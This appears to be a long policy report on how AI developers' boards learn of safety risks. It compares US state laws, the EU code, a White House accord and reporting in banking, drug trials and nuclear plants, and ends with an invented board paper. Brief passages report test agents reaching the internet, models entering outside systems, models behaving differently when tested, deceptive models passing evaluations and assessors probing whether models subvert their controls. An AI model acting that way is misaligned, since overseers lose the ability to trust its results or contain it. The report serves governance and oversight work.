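The law doesn't require anyone to give the auditor's report to the directors. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Directors could first learn of a bad audit from the company's website unless they arrange to receive the full report earlier. The law also lets "the developer" choose its auditor, so management can do so without the board. A board safety committee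 would be in a stronger position if it hired the auditor and met with it without managers present.

The audit also does not have to cover the channel for staff disclosures. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the text limits it to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the staff channel is in a different section. An auditor could complete the required work without checking whether any employee's disclosure had reached the directors, although a thorough auditor might check this as part of the internal controls.

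A federal rule could weaken the channel further. Illinois will let developers comply with SB 315 by following a federal law or guidance document that the state designates as equivalent, but only to the extent that they meet the federal standard. To qualify, a federal rule must cover incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits. It does not have to include a staff channel or any report to directors, so a developer might argue that it no longer owes its board the quarterly disclosures. Similar provisions in New York and California apply only to incident reporting.

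### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the severe, large-scale risks of the most advanced models. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

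Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote that chapter. Its rules on responsibility divide the management of systemic risk into four jobs:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks. A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, should do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs to executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product.
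- **Support and monitoring** means helping those executives and checking their work. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, should do this and should not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** means establishing whether the whole process is adequate. Internal auditors do this, with outsiders where appropriate, and give their conclusions to the board in its supervisory role or to the other independent body.

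The phrase "supervisory role" reflects the structure of many European companies, which have one board to manage the business and another to supervise it. In an American company with a single board, outside directors do most of the supervising.

This scheme assigns responsibilities more thoroughly than any of the other official schemes. It lets directors hear from a risk officer and auditors as well as from the executive who wants to release a model. Both roles would be new at many developers, judging by the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. The board is also expected to oversee whether people in these roles have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, which would be a good reason for the SSC to ask for its own analysts.

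But the code doesn't specify when assurance must reach the board or what it must contain. An annual opinion that the process is adequate might be enough, even if directors never saw a particular model's results. A company can also assign oversight to an independent body other than its board, and its directors might then receive nothing under these rules. In a corporate group, the directors who do receive the assurance may have little involvement in the release decision. At OpenAI, for example, they might be the Irish subsidiary's directors, who, unlike the SSC, cannot halt a release.

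The EU authorities receive more specific reports. A developer that follows the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time the model enters the market, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer also reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where this is necessary to reduce risk. Under the AI Act, the EU's general whistleblower rules also apply to reports of violations. These rules require a company to reply to the employee who complained, but not to inform the directors.

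The European Commission (2025) published a list of the code's signatories in August 2025 and noted that some might take time to appear. The listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Microsoft, which ran the 2022 test in India, has therefore also accepted these rules for any covered model of its own, but the code gives OpenAI's directors no right to be told what Microsoft does with OpenAI's models.

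Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, access to models and recalls, and to impose fines. It could therefore ask a developer to name the people who hold the four jobs and to produce what its auditors told the board. It is still unclear how much a board must see before the Commission accepts that it is supervising.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the most direct promise of reports to directors. President Trump and six company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

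The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Each company will then appoint an independent committee of its board to "oversee and receive reports" from the teams running the controls and all the auditors, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems the teams or auditors find.

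On its face, this lets evaluators and auditors report to directors without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to less, since the staff panel reports to the committee through leadership. The accord also applies during training, so the reports should begin long before a launch. If OpenAI had followed the accord in May 2026, the team monitoring its tests would have had a committee to report to when agents reached the internet.

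The promise is weak because it has no deadlines, no list of what reports must contain and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump described the accord as morally binding. The quoted text also doesn't explain what makes a committee independent. Alphabet might name its existing audit committee, and it's unclear which board would appoint one for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

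The promise could still have some legal effect. A developer that falsely told the public it had set up such a committee might break California's rule against misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. Directors of a company that had signed the accord would find it harder to explain in a Delaware oversight suit why no committee was responsible for model safety.

Under another federal measure, information can reach the government without reaching directors. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to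 make the framework for these reviews public. If government testers find a flaw, they will probably tell their contact at the company. A board would be wise to require that person to report the finding to its safety committee before release.

### Paperwork and informed directors

A sceptic could object that these requirements will produce documents without informing directors. Lawyers will write the frameworks, summaries and transparency reports for regulators and the public, and word them to limit the company's liability. Directors may then receive a list showing that everything was filed on time and take it as evidence that the models are safe. Blue Bell's board heard nothing about listeria despite similar paperwork. The new laws might even make things worse if managers spend time on required summaries instead of explaining a worrying result to the board.

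This is largely right about documents written for outsiders. A summary of internal-use risk could be accurate and still omit an evaluator's doubts. Compliance with the state laws also depends mainly on whether a company published, reported and followed its own framework, which it can do without its directors understanding the documents.

The laws give directors a rule to ask about. Managers will find it harder to brush off a part-time director who asks whether the company has complied with a statute than one who is merely curious about a test, because a wrong answer could lead to a penalty. Delaware law also gives directors their own reason to insist. Because the laws identify specific documents, a director can request the last internal-use summary sent to California, the part of a transparency report that the company removed, or the unredacted Illinois audit without first suspecting that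 something went wrong.

The reply works only for matters the laws cover. It would have been little help with the agents' message board in May or the decision to restart tests in July, neither of which clearly required a report to anyone. It also depends on directors knowing the rules well enough to use them. Legislators could fix this by requiring a developer to give its board an unredacted copy of anything it sends to the state, on the same day. This would add little work, since the company would already have written the document.

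The table lists who must receive what under each instrument. For the code and the accord, it lists what companies that follow them have agreed to do.

| Instrument | Directors | Public authorities | Public | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff disclosures and company responses, at least quarterly | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Framework; material changes within 30 days; transparency report by deployment | Law since 1 January 2026 |
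| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on an agreed schedule; critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | Same as California | Law from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Staff disclosures and company responses, at least quarterly | Internal-use risk summaries, as in New York; critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger; redacted audit within 30 days of receipt | Same as California, plus audit summary and redacted audit within 30 days of receipt | Law from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
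| EU code of practice | Auditors' conclusions on risk management, with no deadline; another independent body may receive them instead | Model report around market entry; serious incidents within two to 15 days | Summaries of framework and model reports, where necessary | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Reports from control teams and from internal and outside auditors, with no deadline | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary, since 29 September 2026 |

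## How banks, drug trials and nuclear plants inform their overseers

Most of the new AI rules let a developer decide what its directors see and when. Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators have worked for decades under more detailed rules for reporting technical risks to an overseer. In a drug trial the overseer is a committee of outside experts rather than a board of directors, and at a nuclear plant much of the reporting goes to the government.

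### Model risk at banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much a portfolio could lose and how much cash to keep. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. The OCC's version (2011) called for banks to validate every model, or check that it works as intended, generally using people who neither built nor used it and had no stake in the result.

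Validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. Risk-control staff could restrict a model's use or grant temporary exceptions with controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation.

Under the guidance, senior managers were to report regularly to directors on significant risk from individual models and from all the models together, and on compliance with the bank's own policy. Internal auditors were to report separately to the board or its delegate. They were also to judge, among other things, whether validators had the right incentives to find and report problems. The guidance set no interval for either report.

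The agencies withdrew this guidance in April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical review by objective experts with enough standing to get a model changed. But it has no passage on boards of directors, so the withdrawn guidance is the more useful precedent for AI developers on board reporting. The replacement also no longer specifies that control staff should be able to restrict a model, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, although the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use them, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

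A binding US rule gives directors of the largest banks a source of information about risk other than the chief executive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) covers bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $100 billion in assets. Each must have a board committee that deals only with risk, led by a director who has not worked for the company in the past three years. A chief risk officer reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive. The officer must report to the committee at least quarterly on emerging risks and on deficiencies in how the company manages risk. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment.

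Federal regulations require a foreign bank's US risk officer to report directly to both the US risk committee and the parent company's global risk officer (eCFR). OpenAI's oversight is similarly split between two boards. It could solve this problem by having one officer report to both the commercial company's board and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 despite rules like these. The Federal Reserve's review the following month found that management had not given directors adequate information about the bank's risks. The bank had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its own model showed that it had breached its limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bank's actual position. A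 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, cites the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's finding that Signature Bank, which also failed in March 2023, did so because of poor management without adequate risk controls.

An AI developer could repeat what Silicon Valley Bank did if it rewrites a test or raises a threshold after a model fails. Regular reports to directors should therefore list the changes staff have made to the tests since the last report and show the results under the old and new versions side by side.

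### Data monitoring committees

In many large drug trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug and who is getting a placebo or an older treatment. The sponsor, the company paying for the trial, doesn't know how the groups compare while the trial is running either. A data monitoring committee sees that comparison so that it can find out before the trial ends if the drug is killing people. The committee is a small group of doctors and at least one statistician who take no part in running the trial.

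In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance for sponsors on how data monitoring committees for clinical trials should work. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, and the FDA advises sponsors to avoid people with serious financial or scientific conflicts of interest. The FDA requires a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but it recommends one for large trials that measure deaths or serious illness.

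Before the first interim analysis, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter that covers when the committee meets, what it sees and which statistical results would justify stopping the trial. A statistician, preferably independent of the sponsor, then matches patients to their treatments and prepares the comparison. The sponsor's staff can attend the open session of each meeting, which deals with matters such as recruitment and missing data. Only the committee and the statistician attend the closed session, where they compare deaths and side effects between the groups.

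After its closed session, a drug trial's monitoring committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If the committee sees no problem, it tells the sponsor little more than to continue, and the minutes of the closed session stay confidential until the trial ends. If they knew the interim results, the sponsor's managers might change the trial to favour their drug, and doctors might stop enrolling patients in a group that seemed to be doing worse.

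The committee must also avoid mistaking chance for a real effect. If statisticians test an ineffective drug once at the usual 5 percent level, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference. If they test the accumulating data five times and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Committees therefore often require much stronger evidence of benefit at early looks. AI developers face a similar problem when they test one checkpoint after another and present the one that passes. A director should ask how many versions and test runs came before the successful result.

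The committee only makes recommendations to the sponsor, which decides whether to follow them. Outside pressure on the sponsor comes from the FDA, which can put a trial on hold. Sponsors must also report serious, unexpected suspected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.

A committee's independence also depends on whom it can talk to. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79 percent effective in a mainly American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which government scientists had helped to set up, wrote to the company and to federal health agencies that the announcement might rest on outdated information. One of the agencies made the concern public within hours, and AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 percent that week. The difference was small, but if the board had been able to write only to AstraZeneca,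 the public might never have known of its objection.

The monitoring committee in a drug trial sends its recommendation to whoever the sponsor names in the charter, normally someone in management, so the arrangement doesn't guarantee that the sponsor's directors are well informed. An AI developer copying it would have to add the chair of its board safety committee as a recipient.

### Nuclear plants

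American nuclear plants have traditionally had two review committees. One consists of the plant's senior staff and advises the plant manager. The other advises senior executives and includes people who don't run the plant day to day, often including some from outside the company.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set rules for both committees in the standard licence terms it used in the 1970s and 1980s. The second committee had to meet at least every six months and send its reviews to the responsible vice president within 14 days. If the plant's committee disagreed with the plant manager, the manager still made the decision, but the committee had to notify the vice president and the second committee in writing within 24 hours. Many operators have since moved these terms from their licences into their quality assurance programmes, so the details vary.

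The 24-hour rule would take little work to adopt. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was divided or leadership rejected its recommendation, staff could send the SSC's chair a one-page note the next day. This would not slow a release that everyone supports.

Nuclear plants must report events on a stricter timetable. Operators must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the kind of event, and usually send a written report within 60 days. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as the one on cooling system pressure, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees. OpenAI had no comparable rule when it restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

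One NRC regulation, Part 21, comes close to requiring companies to inform their directors of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Staff must generally evaluate a suspected defect within 60 days of discovering it. If they confirm it, the company must tell "a director or responsible officer" within five working days. That person must make sure the NRC receives an initial notice within two days and a written one within 30, and faces a personal civil penalty for knowingly failing to do so. But a vice president counts as a responsible officer, so a company can comply without telling its outside directors.

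Part 21 also applies to suppliers. If a supplier of safety equipment finds a deviation but can't evaluate it, the supplier must tell the affected customers within five working days of realising it can't. This rule is a useful precedent for contractors such as Irregular that test models for several developers.

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had review committees and was subject to these rules. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressurised coolant. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier inspections. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the operator persuaded it to wait until February 2002. In 2006 the operator paid $28 million under an agreement with prosecutors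 and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

Plant staff can easily mislead a committee or regulator that relies on them for its facts. Photographs of the reactor lid, or a visit to it, would have been better evidence than the operator's assurances. An AI developer's directors could similarly have someone they trust read a sample of the raw test transcripts, since members of a board committee would rarely have time to do this themselves.

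### The three arrangements compared

The table shows the main reporting rules. The bank column combines the binding rule on risk officers with the withdrawn 2011 guidance.

| | Banks | Drug trials | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A regular schedule; deficiencies and emerging risks | Dates or numbers of events set in the charter; safety concerns | Listed events and defects; disagreement with the plant manager |
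| Who carries it | Chief risk officer; senior managers and internal auditors (2011) | Statistician to the committee; committee to the sponsor | Plant staff to the NRC; review committees to executives |
| What it contains | Risks, deficiencies and, under the 2011 guidance, compliance with model policy | Full comparison to the committee; only a recommendation to the sponsor | What happened, its cause and the repair |
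| Deadline | At least quarterly for the risk officer; none set in 2011 for model risk | Set in the charter; 15 or seven days for certain side effects | One to eight hours by telephone; usually 60 days in writing |
| Who can stop the activity | Control staff could restrict a model (2011) | Sponsor, on the committee's advice; FDA | Operator; NRC, which must approve restart after a safety limit is exceeded |

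### Which features would work for AI

Statistical stopping rules in drug trials depend on outcomes that everyone agrees how to count, such as deaths. Banks can compare the losses a model predicted with their actual losses. Nobody can check in the same way whether an AI model would help a novice make a pathogen, because the developer's job is to prevent the event it is trying to predict. A precise stopping boundary would therefore give directors false confidence in most tests of dangerous capabilities.

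Safeguards are easier to check. Before release, staff could predict how often people will get past a model's filters, then report the actual rate to directors a month later. They could also track overrides, as in the 2011 bank guidance, which treated frequent overrides of a bank's model as a sign that the model might need revision. If leadership often overrides the Safety Advisory Group, directors should ask whether the group is too cautious or leadership is too eager to release.

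A charter written in advance is useful even where measurement is poor. It could require staff to tell the SSC about any result within a set distance of a threshold, any failed safeguard test and any request from the evaluators for more time. The distance would be somewhat arbitrary, but managers could not choose it after seeing the result.

AI also lacks the long records of the older industries. Nuclear operators learn from decades of event reports from one another's plants, while the most capable AI models have existed for months. Estimates of how likely a model is to cause a disaster are therefore much less reliable than estimates of how likely a pump is to fail. This is a reason to distrust a single risk figure in a board paper, and to report incidents so that the industry builds the record it lacks.

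The speed of change is a bigger obstacle. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each bank model at least once a year, and bank risk committees may meet only quarterly, but AI developers can change a model every week. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. In it, the OCC acknowledges that a one-off validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes through updates or new prompts, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no new duties for banks.

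A nuclear rule on plant changes offers a better solution than more frequent meetings. An operator can alter a plant without asking the NRC first if a written evaluation shows that the change meets set criteria, such as no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. The operator must keep the evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. An AI developer could screen each new version in the same way, by asking whether it adds tools, reaches new users or weakens safeguards. Minor updates would go ahead with a short written record, and the rest would go to the review panel. Under such a rule, Altman and Murati could have checked in 2023 whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

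Drug sponsors and AI developers both design their own tests, so this common criticism of AI developers doesn't by itself rule out the comparison. Drug trials differ in that the sponsor fixes the plan beforehand, an independent statistician can run the interim analysis, and the FDA can examine the data before it approves the drug. A developer could copy the first two steps by registering its test plan with the board safety committee and letting outsiders analyse the results. Even then, some AI models, unlike drugs, can distinguish a test from real use, and independent analysis would not correct results that a model had distorted by behaving differently when tested.

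Keeping results from managers would be a mistake at an AI developer, because researchers need to see a dangerous result at once to contain the model or repair its safeguards. Developers could usefully take from trial committees a second route for the same result, from the evaluators to someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. That person would also need the means to act. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC warned that a reviewer without the expertise, information and authority to halt an AI system gives little meaningful oversight.

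In all three industries, a public authority can intervene if the company ignores its reviewers. AI developers have weaker outside checks, and no American regulator has to approve the restart of a test, so the board has to do part of a regulator's work. OpenAI's SSC is well placed to do this because it can halt a release, while a drug trial committee can only recommend stopping. The SSC could also require its chair's approval before staff restart a test in which a model has entered an outside system. But if it required approval after every small breach of a test environment, it would cause long delays and might tempt staff to classify breaches as something else.

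AI developers would also have more trouble finding independent reviewers. A drug company can appoint heart specialists from universities and hospitals, most of whom will never work for it. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a test work for a developer, used to, or own shares in one. A strict rule against such ties could leave a committee that managers can easily mislead, so a developer may have to accept former employees but exclude anyone who still holds its shares or is seeking a job there.

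## Expert surveys and proposals on what to report and who should report it

In April and May 2023, before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had published a safety framework, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts how companies that want to build AGI should manage its risks (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Other researchers have since proposed auditors and assessors who would report to directors, and in November 2026 OpenAI gave one outside group a way to reach its board's safety committee.

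### What experts and developers have told surveys

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and other organisations to take a survey, and 51 (55.4 percent) responded. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AI companies should do. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 percent for several practices, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models.

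Most respondents also supported having a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, though none of the three reached 98 percent. About a quarter answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of a company's risks together. That was the highest share for any statement, so AI experts may know little about how large companies handle risk. The statement that companies should treat updates similarly to new models drew one of the higher rates of disagreement, at 13.7 percent. A similar question was behind the GPT-4 Turbo dispute later that year.

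These results record opinion in 2023. The researchers chose people for their expertise instead of drawing a random sample, and abstract statements are easy to agree with. Respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the whole survey. Those who worked at AI companies were more favourable than academics or people in civil society, which is encouraging because they would have to follow the rules. But an employee's anonymous answer doesn't bind the employer, and two years later Stelling and colleagues still gave seven of twelve developers a zero for internal audit. Opinions also can't show whether a board risk committee makes a company safer, or what managers should send it.

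The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers whether they had a plan for keeping AGI controllable. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI each said they had an internal plan, and xAI said it was still working on one. The institute also asked about outside testing before release. xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities of the model in question. Zhipu said it had, but wouldn't name the testers. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and two government institutes, and said the longest continuous access it had given was more than two weeks.

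OpenAI also answered that testers needed its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it had the final say on what went into its system cards, the public reports on new models. A director who reads only the system card may therefore miss something a tester wanted to include. The answers are the companies' own accounts of their practice in 2025 and don't show whether any director received the testers' original reports.

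### Seven possible carriers

Someone has to take a test result to the directors, and each candidate knows different things.

| Carrier | Best placed to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The recommendation and the business reasons for it | Usually wants the release, and controls much of what else the board hears |
| Head of safety | Test results, safeguards and incidents | Answers to the chief executive and may be judging her own team's work |
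| Chief risk officer | Risk across all models and departments | Depends on the safety team for technical facts |
| General counsel | What laws, contracts and review rules require | Has reason to keep bad news out of writing |
| Internal audit | Whether staff followed the rules and how reliable the other reports are | Few people know both auditing and AI |
| Outside assessors | Findings that managers overlooked or might soften | See only what the company lets them see |
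| Staff channels | Doubts and breaches that managers have not passed on | Slow, and dependent on people who may fear for their jobs |

The chief executive is responsible to the board for the whole company, so directors will always want his recommendation. But it is risky for him to also report other people's conclusions. In the disputes over the GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly misreported what a review panel had approved and what lawyers had advised. The panel's secretary and the general counsel could have sent those facts to the board directly in a few lines.

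A head of safety is well placed to write most reports because she can answer the directors' follow-up questions. But if the chief executive sets her pay and can dismiss her, she needs protection when they disagree. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, as at large American banks, has more of that protection. He can also compare a model's risks with the company's other risks, though appointing him adds little if he only forwards the head of safety's summary.

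General counsels are better suited to reporting legal facts than safety judgments. They know which approvals a contract requires and whether the company has told a regulator something it hasn't told its directors, and they represent the company rather than its chief executive. But they are also the people most likely to worry about how a memo would read in court, so they shouldn't edit the evaluators' findings.

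Staff reporting channels work best as a check on what everyone else reports. Even where the law requires employees' disclosures to reach directors each quarter, a board can't rely on a worried employee to supply facts that a manager should have reported.

### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that checks whether the company's risk management works. Unlike a safety team, it would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

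He bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk much as the EU code of practice does. At an AI developer, researchers and product managers would form the first line, the safety team and the risk officer would form the second, and internal auditors would form the third. The risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how much to trust that estimate.

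Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's own tests may mislead, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- Staff may never test for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how staff choose their tests and find out what other developers test for.
- Results from a laboratory may not hold in the real world. Auditors could use the first results to predict later ones and see how often the predictions are right.
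- The people who build a model may play down a worrying result. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss results and challenge biased readings.
- Most tests measure what a model does without explaining why, so a deceptive model might pass. Auditors with enough technical skill could test how well the model deceives.

The last task would probably suit a research team better than auditors. The third is more practical, since an auditor doesn't need to be a leading scientist to notice that the board paper describes a result more mildly than the evaluator's notes do. Auditors could also check whether staff follow the safety framework when doing so sets the company back, for example when it requires a pause.

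Schuett also suggests internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could speak to an auditor outside the chain of command without taking secrets out of the company, and the auditor could report the concern to the board.

Schuett acknowledges three limits. Auditing causes friction, because researchers will resent the interruptions and may fear that auditors will find their mistakes. Senior managers can gain informal control over auditors, even those who are formally independent. The benefits also depend on having able auditors, and few people understand both AI and auditing. Schuett recommends that developers train some auditors in AI and teach some AI governance experts to audit.

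A board can reduce the risk of capture by directly appointing the head of internal audit, setting her pay and meeting her without managers present. The shortage of good candidates is harder to solve. A developer that can find only two might do better to have them check a few important releases closely than to spread them across the whole company.

The evidence for internal audit comes from other kinds of companies. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He found no study of internal audit at a frontier AI developer and no public evidence that any such developer had an internal audit team. His case therefore rests mostly on the argument that part-time directors need a source of information other than the managers they oversee. That argument is convincing, and the events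 at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 strengthen it.

### Outside audits

Outsiders are harder for managers to influence, but they know less about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to confidential information so they can verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover a company's public products, its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions.

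Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

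Directors could use these levels to find out how much of an auditor's conclusion still depends on trusting what management said. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For example, if an audit assumed that a model couldn't browse the internet, directors would know that the conclusion lapsed once the model could.

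Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public could receive a redacted version. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal includes safeguards against auditors' conflicts of interest, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to oversee auditors.

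### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers used to see a model mainly at the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training, internal use and monitoring as they happen.

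Altman promised in September 2026 to give such assessors "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced in November give them considerably less access. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the Apollo staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears her managers is therefore unlikely to approach them.

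METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally.

Only Transluce is known to have a way to reach the directors. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce first takes any dispute about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if necessary, raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

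The escalation clause in these terms concerns the conditions of the work, so it doesn't clearly cover an assessor who finds something dangerous partway through and wants to warn a director that day. Transluce also doesn't specify whether it or OpenAI's management will deliver the findings to the committee. The SSC could settle both points by asking Transluce to send its report directly to the chair and call him about anything urgent.

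The committee's copy matters because the public version will be less complete. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

There is less evidence that the other three assessors can report to directors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes passages about them from OpenAI's announcement. Those passages mention no route to directors, although the assessors' contracts may provide one. ITPro reports that OpenAI has linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. Under the accord, an independent board committee receives all auditors' reports, so the SSC has a good argument for demanding full reports from all four assessors.

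Critics doubt that the assessors are independent enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they may interview. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce have published support much of the criticism. Approving team members is easier to defend, since Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Choosing the interviewees is more worrying, because managers can steer assessors away from employees who have doubts.

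thezvi makes a point that matters more for directors, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even a perfect report from Apollo on whether models subvert their controls wouldn't tell the SSC whether staff had skipped a required review. An internal auditor could, and so could an outside auditor with a wider scope.

### An invented board paper

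The following example is invented. A developer called Alder wants to let a search company, Marlow, try its new model, Heron, on some of Marlow's customers. Under Alder's rules, the board safety committee must approve any limited release through a partner. The committee would receive a two-page paper with this content:

| Part of the paper | What the directors read |
|---|---|
| Decision asked for | Management asks the committee to approve a four-week trial from 22 March. The committee could instead approve it for English-speaking users only, or wait until 5 April for more tests. |
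| Model version | Heron checkpoint 4.2, finished on 1 March. Marlow will use it through Alder's servers and cannot change it. |
| Features | Web search: the review panel approved it on 8 March. Reading users' files: the panel approved it on 10 March on condition that Marlow deletes the files within a day, which Marlow has not confirmed. Running computer code: not approved, and switched off. |
| Users exposed | 20,000 adults, of whom 12,000 use Marlow in English and 8,000 in Portuguese. They will know that they are testing a new model. |
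| Tests run | Attacks on the filters in English, on checkpoint 4.2. Questions about making a pathogen, on the earlier checkpoint 4.1. Cybersecurity tests, on 4.2. |
| Tests skipped | Attacks on the filters in Portuguese, and conversations longer than an hour. Staff ran out of time. |
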